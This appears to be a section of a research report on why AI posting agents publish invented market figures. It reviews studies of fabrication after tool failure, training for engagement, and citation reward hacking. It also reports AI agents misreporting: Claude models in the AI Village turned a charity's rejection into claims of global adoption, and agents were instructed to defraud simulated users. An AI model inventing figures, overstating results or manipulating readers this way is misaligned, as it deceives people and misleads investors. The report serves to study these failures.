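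In each case the prompt looks as if the operator had never connected a data source. It still contains the persona and the request for a post, but no prices. An account could publish accurate figures for weeks, lose its data feed one night and continue in the same voice with invented ones. The guide also includes a better example, in which the prompt has a heading for known facts and the code fills in "No relevant facts" when it finds none.

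A separate guide, elizaOS's *Providers*, describes a partial remedy. When a provider crashes, the framework puts an error message into the prompt so that the model can take it into account. But a provider that finds no data still adds nothing to the prompt, and the guide's sample code does this on purpose. The framework also adds no message if the provider catches its own error, as code written like the sample in the *Compose State Guide* does.

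Stored information can also go missing without warning. A digest of user problems from elizaOS (2026) lists a bug that, under one setting, silently drops an agent's responses from its memory, and another that saves memories in a form the agent can't retrieve.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference an error message makes. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values from fictional company records, such as an account balance or the number of items in stock. The model had to look up each value with a tool, which never returned a usable one. They classed a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's reply could not support, or if it withheld the value and gave a false reason, such as a policy that didn't exist. The main results cover 688 questions, 86 for each type of failure.

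| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Status "error", after a server fault or a timeout | 0.0% |
| Status "ok", reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Status "ok", no data | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", value out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", value unreadable | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

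The model reported the failure every time the tool returned an error, but it often answered anyway when the tool indicated success and returned nothing useful. Some of these answers only repeated the garbled or redacted text as if it were the value, so the higher rates include answers that weren't invented figures. A model from the same family did the grading, and the researchers compared its grades with a person's on only 30 responses, but a gap between 0% and 45% is too wide for grading errors to explain.

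The "no data" row is the closest match to the ElizaOS sample code. In the experiment, though, the model's context showed that it had called a tool and that the result was empty. A provider that returns empty text leaves no sign that anything is missing, which could push the rate above 8.1%. The rate could also be lower, because the experiment's questions required an exact value and a tweet can be written without one.

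Incomplete data may be more dangerous than no data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford's *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested four AI agents on tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made the tools fail in nine ways. The agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3% of the 2,100 runs. When a tool returned only part of the data, the share rose to 38.3%. In one run, an agent received half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

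That $32,000 counts as misreported because it comes from real rows. A market recap could go wrong in the same way if a data service returned only half of a day's trades. The total would come from real sales but be too low, which a reader could see by comparing it with the full record.

Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the failed reply was responsible by changing only what the tool returned. The agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, about 20% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit statement that the data was unavailable. The agents seldom questioned partial data. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or corrupted data, they repeated the request no more than once. Adding an instruction never to make up a value lowered the overall rate of false answers to 13.7%, but it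 didn't lower the rate for partial data, presumably because the agents didn't detect that anything was missing and so didn't apply the instruction.

Meilisearch's *Handle errors and fallbacks*, written for developers who connect a search engine to a model, warns that the model may hallucinate an answer when a search finds nothing. Genkit's *Agent error handling*, from a toolkit for building AI applications, recommends passing certain tool problems to the model so it can explain them to the user. A posting agent has no user to explain them to, so its software would also need a rule that cancels the post.

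### Short posts and confident claims

The example agent's prompt sets a length limit and asks for only the tweet. Both instructions could make errors more likely, though the evidence comes from other kinds of writing.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models on factual questions and on questions with a false premise, some taken from satirical news sites. It compared neutral instructions with instructions to be brief, such as "Answer the question briefly". Asking for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with accuracy falling by up to 20%. The researchers, who work at Giskard, a Paris company that tests AI systems, suspect that a short answer leaves the model no room to correct a false assumption, GovTech reported. A request for a tweet about yesterday's record sale would contain such an assumption if there had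 been no record sale.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) seems to contradict this, since it found that incorrect answers tend to be longer than correct ones. It suggests that a model elaborates to keep a false answer coherent. Both results can be true. *The Illusion of Progress* compared answers whose length the model had chosen, and a model may ramble when it doesn't know something. Le Jeune and colleagues changed the instruction and observed the effect, which is closer to an operator setting a 280-character limit. Neither study tested social media posts.

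Asking for "nothing else" may also matter because it discourages the model from writing out its reasoning first. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their agents, the rate of false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the rate of correct ones stayed the same. With reasoning, an agent sometimes wrote that a result looked incomplete and then didn't use it. Many newer models reason in a separate step before they answer, so asking them for only the tweet may do no harm.

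Le Jeune and colleagues varied how confident the user sounded. When the user sounded sure of a false claim, 10 of the 17 models became significantly worse at rejecting it, with accuracy falling by up to 15%. This matters mostly for replies. The ElizaOS example agent checks for mentions every five minutes and prompts the model for a "helpful, friendly reply", so someone who firmly states a false price may get the account to agree. The study did not test whether instructing a model to sound confident makes it invent more.

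### How an invention grows

An invented figure may carry over into later posts. The ElizaOS Twitter plugin includes recent tweets in the prompt for the next tweet. If these include the account's own, a price that the model made up in the morning can appear in its prompt that afternoon, with nothing to distinguish it from a fact.

Models don't always repeat their mistakes. *HalluHard* (2026) measured how many incorrect references from the first turn of a conversation appeared again in later turns. The share ranged from about 4% for most of the Claude and DeepSeek models tested to 20% for GPT-5.2. But those models were answering new questions, and an agent promoting something has more occasion to repeat a claim.

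A detailed example comes from the AI Village, a long-running project in which AI agents, each with its own computer and internet access, share a group chat and pursue goals set by the organisers. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

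One goal was to reduce poverty, and the agents had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered their emails, and it turned down Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in separate replies. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had at least "engaged" with the message and must have looked at the tool. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof", meaning evidence of approval that would persuade others.

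The claim grew as the agents wrote more emails. Sonnet 4.5 told another charity that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, but o3, an OpenAI model in the village, had run that test. Later, Sonnet 4.5 credited the testing to a senior director at Heifer. Claude Haiku 4.5 announced that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Over tens of emails, Opus 4.1 worked up to the claim "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Each new email could build on the previous one, and no single step went all the way from a refusal to a global deployment.

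Missing data can't explain all of this. Tekofsky found that the memory notes accompanying every prompt to Opus 4.1 contained both Sonnet 4.5's claim about social proof and Opus's own record of the rejection. Opus wrote the false version even though the software had supplied the correct information.

The agents invented figures in the same way when they promoted a daily puzzle game. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up teacher testimonials and player counts. Its reasoning contained no calculation or source, only a note that the email should have "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". The model had planned to include a statistic before it had one, much as a market recap has a place for a price. According to Tekofsky, the agents mostly began with accurate emails about the game and became inaccurate over five to ten messages, though Sonnet 4.5 began with a false claim.

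When the o3 model couldn't find a piece of information, it often made up a plausible substitute. Asked to set up a Twitter account, it got stuck and proposed a made-up account name and password. Asked to build a personal website, it invented a person named Alex Doe to put on it. Tekofsky suspects that o3 comes to treat such inventions as real after the software compresses its memory to save space, because the summary keeps the name or number but drops the note that it is fake. Tekofsky found many more cases of this in o3 than in the other models but gives no count, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess. A posting agent could, in the same way, come to treat a sample price that someone entered while testing the software as real.

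Messages from other people can also influence what a posting agent writes. Truth Terminal is an account on X that Andy Ayrey, an AI enthusiast from New Zealand, started in June 2024. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of the account's history, explains that Ayrey further trained an open model on about 500 strange conversations between chatbots. He then connected it to X through a simulated command line, where the model types a command to publish a post. The account became known for promoting an obscene internet meme. The meme was already in its training material, but the account first mentioned it in July 2024, about three hours after a user sent it a question containing a related vulgar phrase.

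Something similar probably happened with a token called Russell. On 21 October 2024, Truth Terminal briefly endorsed the token, and its price rose by 30% within hours. Repeated mentions of the word "Russell" in the messages reaching the model appear to have influenced the post. This is an inference from how the account had picked up words before, because the reconstruction doesn't trace the source of the endorsement. Ten days earlier, Ayrey had asked the account directly whether it endorsed another new token, GOAT, and it said yes 12 minutes later. The prices of small tokens change for many reasons, and traders may have expected other traders to react to the Russell post. The post could have had this effect without anyone giving the model information about Russell's value.

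Both people and programs read such posts. Wang and Saxena (2026) found in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that AI trading agents often act on fabricated news.

### What serious operators connect

One objection is that these programs are demonstrations, and a tutorial has to be short, so it omits whatever would distract from the lesson. Someone who runs a market account for a living would connect live prices, so it would be unfair to judge that person's software by a beginner's example.

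The objection is partly right. ElizaOS supports live data, and one of the custom actions in its *Providers* guide fetches a token's current price. One of the example bots retrieves the likes and reposts on an account's recent tweets, adds them up in ordinary code and inserts the totals into a fixed text, so the model never writes a number. Research agents such as Aixbt presumably have some data connections, since they would be of little use without them.

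Even the last example in the collection, a bot that the documentation calls "production-ready", has no data source and no check on content. It waits four to eight hours between posts. Its "safety settings" consist of a limit on retries and a test mode for developers, and its monitoring records errors and the ID numbers of published posts. The bot is meant for chat about technology and isn't presented as covering markets. But an operator who gave it a market persona would have to know already that a data source and content check were missing, because the configuration includes no warning.

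Adding real information takes extra work. In the Discord exchange from February 2025, another user asked how to make an agent post specific information from its own knowledge folder, and the developer told them to edit the template. An operator who skips this step still gets a working account that posts on schedule, and the posts may look no worse. Nobody has counted how many market accounts run with a data connection, so we can't tell from the templates whether the fault is common or, as the objection holds, confined to beginners. Careful operators also still face silent failures, and whether a working data feed would fix the fault is a separate question.

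A more serious problem for this explanation is that models behave differently in the same software. In the AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, while the Claude models were inventing endorsements. Seven emails are weak evidence, though, because the Claude models had often stayed accurate for about that many. Kaynar and colleagues made a better comparison by giving four agents the same tasks and the same faults. DeepSeek-V4 gave false answers in 5.5% of runs and the small model Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. An operator can evidently reduce the problem by choosing another model.

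In the same study, the type of fault explained about 6.1% of the variation in false answers, and the choice of model explained about 3.8%. This suggests that the surroundings matter slightly more than the model, but most of the variation came from neither. The comparison depends on which models and faults the researchers chose. With four models of equal ability, for example, the choice of model would have explained less.

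The best evidence for blaming the software comes from Sethi and colleagues, who changed the instructions but kept the same model. None of the standard prompts they examined from nine agent frameworks specified what the model should do when a tool fails. CrewAI's prompt, which had the firmest wording about giving a final answer, produced the highest rate of dishonest responses among the framework prompts they tested, at 24.67%. They then added a short instruction to their own prompt that required the model to write a line marking the retrieval as "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Dishonest responses fell from 97 out of 688 to 6. Two other instructions told the model to check the tool's reply but gave it no such way to report a failure, and these left 31 and 45 dishonest responses.

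The improvement was smaller in the frameworks' own prompts. Even so, a few lines of text cut CrewAI's rate from 28.29% to 6.09% on the questions held back for testing, without any retraining of the model. A posting loop could also look for "FAILED" in the status line and skip the post. This wouldn't work in the ElizaOS example agent as it stands, because its code has no step that could skip a post and its prompt forbids the model to write anything except the tweet.

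## Third explanation: invented figures earn attention and money

The third explanation is that operators have little reason to stop the false figures. A post with an invented price may bring its operator readers, reward payments or a higher price for a token the operator owns, while the people who believe it bear the consequences. On this view, figures are invented because of a model's training and software, and the account keeps publishing them because of the money. A stronger version holds that the pursuit of attention also creates new inventions, because a system that adjusts its posts to please an audience will learn to include invented figures.

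### Training a model to win likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the stronger version with two open models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the models to win over an audience with sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, short speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They always gave the model the product description, biography or article to work from. In the social media prompt, they asked for as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts".

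GPT-4o mini, another language model, played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two versions of a message, gave its thoughts and picked one. El and Zou trained the model that wrote the messages in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the version that most characters preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the characters' thoughts.

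Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on new material. The best results were a win rate of 57.5% on social media (Qwen with text feedback), 56.3% in sales (Llama with rejection fine-tuning) and 54.9% in elections (Llama with text feedback). In the paper's abstract, these results appear as a 7.5% boost in engagement, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 4.9% gain in vote share, but those figures are the number of percentage points by which each win rate exceeds 50%.

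El and Zou had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. To detect "disinformation", it checked only whether a text contained numbers or quantitative claims missing from the source. This is a narrow test of disinformation, but it comes very close to measuring invented figures. In one example, an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported at least 78 deaths, and a model trained with text feedback wrote 80.

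According to the abstract, the engagement boost came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both numbers come from Qwen with text feedback. Its share of posts with added figures rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, whose profiles listed only age, sex, education level, income and type of home area. The table gives the share of social media posts with added figures in both experiments.

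| Model and audience | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, characters | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, characters | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

Training increased likes in all eight cases, but it increased the share of posts with added figures in only three, all with Qwen. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The untrained models' rates differ by one to two percentage points between the two experiments, even though the audience doesn't affect how an untrained model writes. Qwen's increases with text feedback are larger than that, so they are probably real. Llama became more popular while adding fewer figures, so a model can gain likes without inventing more figures.

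The changes were smaller in the other two settings, sales and elections, and the abstract combines results from different runs. For sales, it pairs the 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the rise came from Llama with text feedback. In the run that produced the gain, deception rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in added figures and 12.5% in populist language. In the Llama run that produced the gain, those increases were 26.2% and 8.5%. Added figures in speeches rose in all four runs with the first audience but did not change on average with the second.

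### Would real readers reward the same posts?

A language model playing Dorothy is a poor stand-in for someone who trades tokens. El and Zou acknowledge that real readers can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. They tested real people only in the sales setting, where 38 participants chose between pitches Llama wrote before and after it was trained with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. The gain in appeal therefore carried over to people, but the test is not evidence that false claims caused it, because very few of the pitches contained any.

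Much larger experiments with people found a similar trade-off in politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changes to the prompt by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. This makes the trade-off less likely to be a quirk of simulated readers, though a conversation about politics is quite different from a post about yesterday's prices.

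Rewards can influence a posting agent even though operators rarely retrain a model on likes. An operator can rewrite the persona prompt after a post does well, or the agent may see which posts are popular. Brach and colleagues cite research in which agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, shifted their posts towards patterns that had drawn upvotes.

It is less clear that crypto posts are popular on Moltbook. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that they had a lower average score than other posts (34.3 versus 96.3) but drew 35% more comments. The paper identified crypto posts by keywords that included "MOLT", part of the site's own name, so the crypto group contains many unrelated posts. If the pattern holds anyway, an agent would have a reason to write about crypto if it pursued comments, but to avoid it if it pursued upvotes.

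### A trading program that learned to post

Attention is worth more to someone who can trade on it. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) built a simulated stock market from real Nasdaq order records and put two trading programs in it. One, the follower, read simulated social media posts about once a minute, classified their tone, and bought or sold accordingly.

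The other program, the learner, used trial and error to increase the value of its own holdings. It had no other goal and no information about what its actions meant. About every 30 seconds, it chose how many shares to trade and picked a number between −1 and 1. In the first experiment, that number had no effect. In the next, software converted the number into a mood, such as "extremely negative", and had a small Llama model write an analyst's post in that mood. The post then went into the follower's feed.

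When the learner could post, its average daily profit across nine securities rose by 50%, from about $533 to $803. It had learned to set the tone of its posts so that the follower made trades that helped the learner. The follower's average loss grew by 14%, which was less than $3 a day, so most of the learner's extra profit must have come from trades with the rest of the market or from chance. The 50% is rough because profits on most of the securities typically varied by more than $1,000 between runs. Byrd also measured profit on the same hour of trading that the learner had practised on, so the experiment doesn't show that the tactic would work on a new day.

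The learner controlled only the tone, and the Llama model generated the words. One post described 10,000 shares "being unloaded in a matter of minutes", a sale that never happened. The follower's software responded only to tone, so an equally gloomy post without the false number would have worked just as well. Profit therefore explains why the posts sounded gloomy or excited, but the false number was a by-product of how the language model wrote.

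### Payment by the post

Until January 2026, people could earn money directly from crypto posts. "InfoFi" (information finance) apps rewarded X users with tokens for posting. Kaito ran one such scheme, Yaps, and ranked participants on leaderboards. Cookie ran another, Snaps. The apps depended on X's API, which lets outside software exchange data with the site, to track how much engagement each user attracted and to distribute the rewards, according to AMBCrypto's *X cracks down on 'InfoFi' reward models*.

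A posting agent can produce hundreds of posts a day at little cost, far more than a person could write. Coinspeaker's *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* reports that bots published 7.75 million crypto posts on 9 January 2026, an increase of 1,224%, which it attributes to the reward schemes.

On 15 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that X would no longer allow apps that reward users for posting and had cut off the apps' access. He blamed the apps for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam" (reproduced by ForkLog). He expected users' feeds to improve "once the bots realize they’re not getting paid anymore" (quoted in The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies*, 2026). *X API Ban Kills Kaito and InfoFi Crypto Projects* (Shahid, 2026) reported that Kaito then closed Yaps and Cookie ended Snaps.

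Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, said that the company had spent a year trying tighter eligibility rules, higher leaderboard thresholds, filters based on social and blockchain activity, and different rewards. He said spam had largely persisted across crypto, partly because rival schemes had looser rules or none. He didn't list any check on whether posts were accurate.

This is good evidence that payment increases the number of automated posts. It is weaker evidence that payment leads accounts to invent figures, because a scheme that pays for engagement also pays for jokes, compliments and accurate prices. X's ban made it possible to test the link. If payment was responsible, invented figures in crypto posts should have become rarer after 15 January, but nobody seems to have counted them before and after.

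### Holding the token: the case of aixbt

An operator can also make money by owning a token that the posts promote. If the posts attract buyers, the price rises and the operator can sell at a profit. The token may be the account's own. Buyers are then partly paying for the account's fame, so any post that makes it look well informed could help raise the price.

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) describes the X account aixbt as a public agent that gives investment advice and is tied to a memecoin, a token whose price depends mainly on its popularity. In November 2025, the token had 421,080 holders, while the agent managed $3,393 in assets.

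The account's posts sometimes include very exact figures. BeInCrypto's *AI Agent AiXBT Shilled 416 Tokens With a 48% Win Rate* quotes one post saying that a token called MOG had gained 4,823% in a year, compared with 46% for the much larger cryptocurrency Ether. Unlike the ElizaOS tutorial account, aixbt reportedly has data to work from. A blockchain engineer known as Cygaar explained that its software collects posts from crypto accounts, combines them with blockchain records, and uses a language model to turn the results into readable posts.

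The same data is available in a separate terminal, but only to large holders of the token. According to the X user gmoneyNFT, cited by CryptoRank, access required $300,000 worth of tokens. Anyone who held less had to buy more to use the terminal, so a reputation for good information could directly raise demand for the token.

The only published tally of aixbt's record seems to be one BeInCrypto reported, apparently in January 2025. Of 416 tokens the account had promoted, 48% later rose in price, and the average return was 19%. The tally measures price movements, not whether the posts were true, and a false post can raise a price if enough people believe it. MOG rose by nearly 18% shortly after aixbt mentioned it, whether or not the 4,823% figure was correct. Some users complained that the account spoke well of every token. But nobody appears to have audited its factual claims or documented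 a figure it invented, so aixbt illustrates the motive for inventing figures but isn't a confirmed case of it.

Other agents' tokens have paid their holders unevenly. Yu and colleagues examined 11 agents on the Solana blockchain whose tokens had 925,323 holders between them. The holders lost $191.7 million overall, but the top 1% of wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all the gains. Some tokens had a total market value of more than 10,000 times the assets their agents managed, so buyers were evidently paying for something other than those assets. Yu and colleagues didn't establish how many of the winning wallets belonged to operators or examine whether posts had moved the prices.

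An operator who wants outright lies can ask a model for them. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 agents instructed to trick them into sending money. With one exception, the models tested rarely refused. When DeepSeek-R1 controlled the 10 agents, 41% of the simulated users lost money. The agents were told to commit fraud, so the results don't show that a profit motive makes a model invent figures unprompted.

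### How many accounts really run themselves?

Some sceptics think people steer many of the supposedly autonomous accounts. Haseeb Qureshi, a managing partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, called most AI agents "Wizard of Oz" agents with "humans behind the scenes", CryptoRank reports. If he is right, some figures that a model seems to have invented may be lies that a person wrote or requested. In other cases, a person may have seen a figure the model invented and left it up because it was useful.

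Yu and colleagues could follow the blockchain transactions of four prominent agents, including aixbt, but could not tell whether software or a person had started each transaction. It is similarly hard for outsiders to tell whether software or a person wrote a post.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two by how regularly accounts posted. Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, at least four hours apart, to check the site and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which makes the gaps between its posts less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.16. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours have the same average but give 1.5. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and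 those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

Using 14 days of data, Li classified 15.3% of the accounts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. These percentages cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, since the other 82% had posted too little to classify. They also depend heavily on the method. In a version dated five days earlier, with less data and a minimum of three posts, Li classified 26.5% as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced.

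The 0.5 cut-off probably misses many automatic accounts. If an agent checks in on a fixed schedule and posts at random on a share p of its checks, its coefficient of variation is √(1−p). An agent that posts on half its checks therefore scores 0.71 and lands in the unclear group. It would have to post on more than three quarters of them to count as autonomous. Software that reacts to events could even score above 1.0. For example, a program that wrote a market recap whenever a certain person posted would post at the same irregular times as that person. The cut-off can also label a human-prompted account as autonomous, because a person can prompt an agent on a schedule.

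Li's main check on the method uses Moltbook's restart on 3 February 2026, after a security breach had taken it offline. People had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which Li takes as evidence that people returned first. But the 36.9% comes from the earlier version of the paper, and the comparable share in the later version is 54.8%. Elsewhere in the later version, Li contradicts this explanation, saying that autonomous accounts resumed before people did because they needed no manual reconnection. Li uses this to explain why autonomous accounts made up 47.9% of those active from 3 to 6 February.

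The evidence on crypto promotion is also mixed. Li traced the first crypto promotion post to an account with irregular timing. After the restart, crypto promotion made up a smaller share of posts, though promotional posts of all kinds rose from 20.1% to 28.0%. Li suggests that operators with something to sell had the strongest reason to reconnect quickly, which would fit the third explanation. But accounts with promotional wording were no more likely than others to have irregular timing, so the promoters may have been running ordinary automatic agents.

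People were certainly active behind the accounts on Moltbook. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and that the breach had let outsiders post as any agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial collection, nearly all on one day and often within seconds of each other. *Agents in the Wild* suggests that a few operators used many agents to promote tokens. None of this research checked whether the posts were true, so it can't show whether accounts steered by people publish more invented figures than automatic ones.

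### Invention where nobody profits

Profit can't be the first cause in every case, because models also invent figures when nobody stands to gain. Gemini made up values from fictional company records in a laboratory test, and the agents in the AI Village made up player counts for a puzzle game. In El and Zou's own experiment, Llama added figures to 7.78% of its posts before any audience had voted on them.

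Supporters of the third explanation can accept this, because they are mainly explaining why the fault persists. But a fault can also persist because the operator hasn't noticed it, in which case money isn't the reason. The direction of the errors can help distinguish the two cases. An operator who holds a token benefits from invented rallies and generally loses from invented crashes, whereas an operator who hasn't noticed the fault should publish both.

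The Blockchain.News feed published reports of a crash in January and a rally in April. Someone who owned FET would have had no reason to want the crash report. A wish for visitors fits better, since a crash attracts readers as well as a rally does. The leftover instructions about "SEO-friendly keywords" also suggest that someone wanted the items to rank well in search engines.

Even then, nobody has to intend the numbers to be false. El and Zou point out that false posts usually harm the public, while the organisations behind them may answer for that harm only if a court finds them liable. An operator in that position saves money by doing without a data feed or an editor, and loses little when a price is wrong.

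## Do the models know that the figures are invented?

An operator can profit from a false price without intending it to be false. It is harder to settle whether a model could intend it, and this is the first question on which the explanations differ. If an invented figure is an honest error, a model with more knowledge should make fewer of them. If training rewarded the model for text with figures and sources, more knowledge may change little. If the posting software is at fault, a model that gets a clear notice of missing data should report that the data is missing.

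*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers written by AI agents, separates accuracy from honesty. A model is honest if it states what it believes. Suppose a model reports that FET costs $2.15 because that was the price when its training data ended, and it believes the price is still current. The model is inaccurate but honest. A model that has registered that it has no price but still reports $2.15 as fact is dishonest. Many invented figures may fit neither description, because a model might write a number without holding any belief about the price.

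Evidence that a model knows a figure is invented could take several forms. The model might state in its written reasoning that it will pass off a guess as fact. Researchers might find a signal inside the model that separates invented items from real ones. Or the model might behave differently when it expects someone to check. Researchers have seen some version of each in the laboratory, but apparently never with a market price.

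### Nine hundred questions about sources

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models invent things because they are rewarded for it, though it studies citations. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the goal is a well-sourced answer, and the stand-in is an answer that looks well sourced. A reader can tell the difference only by looking up the references. Naboulsi publicly registered the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model.

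The 900 questions covered US federal court cases, academic research and medicine. A third called for well-known works, a third for real works that few others cite, and a third for works that do not exist. For the last group, Naboulsi searched several databases and threw out any invented title that closely resembled a real one.

A model is unlikely to have memorised an obscure paper, so it can hardly give the right reference for one, just as it can't for a paper that doesn't exist. If inability were the only cause, the model should invent references about equally often in both cases. Under the reward explanation, the rates should differ, because an honest answer would look different in each case. Naboulsi's main prediction was that post-training would raise fabrication most for the obscure works, where "fabrication is most tempting".

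The study began with twelve checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of training. They came from three series of open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each series had a base version fresh from pretraining, a version trained to imitate example answers, a version further trained on preferences between answers, and the final release. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. Naboulsi checked the citations against databases and had a language model with web search re-examine every one the databases couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one fabricated citation.

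For the obscure works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in the base versions to 56.7% in the final ones. But it rose about as steeply for the well-known works, so the main prediction failed. It rose more slowly for the works that don't exist, perhaps because it was already high in the base versions.

With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi expected. Adding three more raised that to 83%. With all fifteen, the rate for obscure works went from 8.1% to 44.8%, and the difference from well-known works was slightly in the opposite direction from what Naboulsi expected.

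The overall rise is also weaker evidence about rewards than it looks. Base models rarely cite anything, so they have few chances to invent a source. In the OLMo 2 series, the base version gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers and the final version in 76.3%. Most of the rise had also happened by the end of the imitation stage, in which the model copies examples and nothing scores its answers. Training on preferences added less, and the final stage added nothing measurable. If rewards were the cause, the later stages should have added the most, though whoever picked the examples may have favoured answers with many references.

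### Asking for citations

The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. One version contained only the question, and another added a request for at least two academic citations.

| Checkpoints | Plain question | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| 9 post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| 4 base, after the additions | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
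| 11 post-trained, after the additions | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

In the original twelve checkpoints, asking for citations lowered the fabrication rate in base models and raised it in post-trained ones, and the two changes differed by 47.8 points. With fifteen checkpoints, the difference fell to 41.5 points because of one added base model, Qwen2.5-72B. Its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

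Asking for citations also encourages longer answers, which can contain more mistakes. To control for this, another prompt asked for a thorough answer of several paragraphs without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated in 45.5% of these answers, 28.4 percentage points less than when asked for citations. The gap was 12.6 points before Naboulsi corrected a fault in the checking procedure, so its size is uncertain. Still, length alone doesn't explain the effect.

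Across fifteen checkpoints, the request multiplied the odds of fabrication by a factor 6.75 times as large in post-trained models as in base models. The number of citations explains a good part of this difference, since each additional reference is another chance for a fake. Adjusting for it reduced the ratio to 2.28.

Naboulsi then tested whether a careless reward would favour the fabricating models, using a simple preference model based on how many citations an answer had and whether their format, authors and journals seemed plausible, but not on whether the citations existed. When it compared pairs of answers from the base and final versions of OLMo 2, it preferred the final version's answer 85.8% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 51.6%, close to chance. The preference model was rewarding the number of citations, and how plausible they looked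 added almost nothing. The test shows that a plausible reward would encourage fabrication, but not that developers trained any of these models on such a reward.

Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". The obvious alternative explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions, so a model that is asked for sources and can't look any up will invent them, even if training never rewarded it for faking. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change the reward during training, as Terven and colleagues did for factual questions, and then count the fake references.

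The differences between conditions are more reliable than the percentages. Naboulsi labelled a sample of 150 citations by hand, with no second labeller. In that sample, the checking procedure caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated.

### From citations to prices

The idea that market figures behave the same way is an inference from their similarities to citations. A price from this morning is like an obscure paper, since a true answer exists but the model can't have memorised it. Figures and citations both make a text look researched, and few readers check either. An operator's instruction to use numbers or data where possible also resembles a request for citations. If the parallel holds, that instruction could make a posting agent with no data invent far more figures.

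But a model can guess a new price from an old one, which it can't do for the title of an unknown paper. The study also didn't test any closed commercial models or any model above 72 billion parameters, so it can't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would respond.

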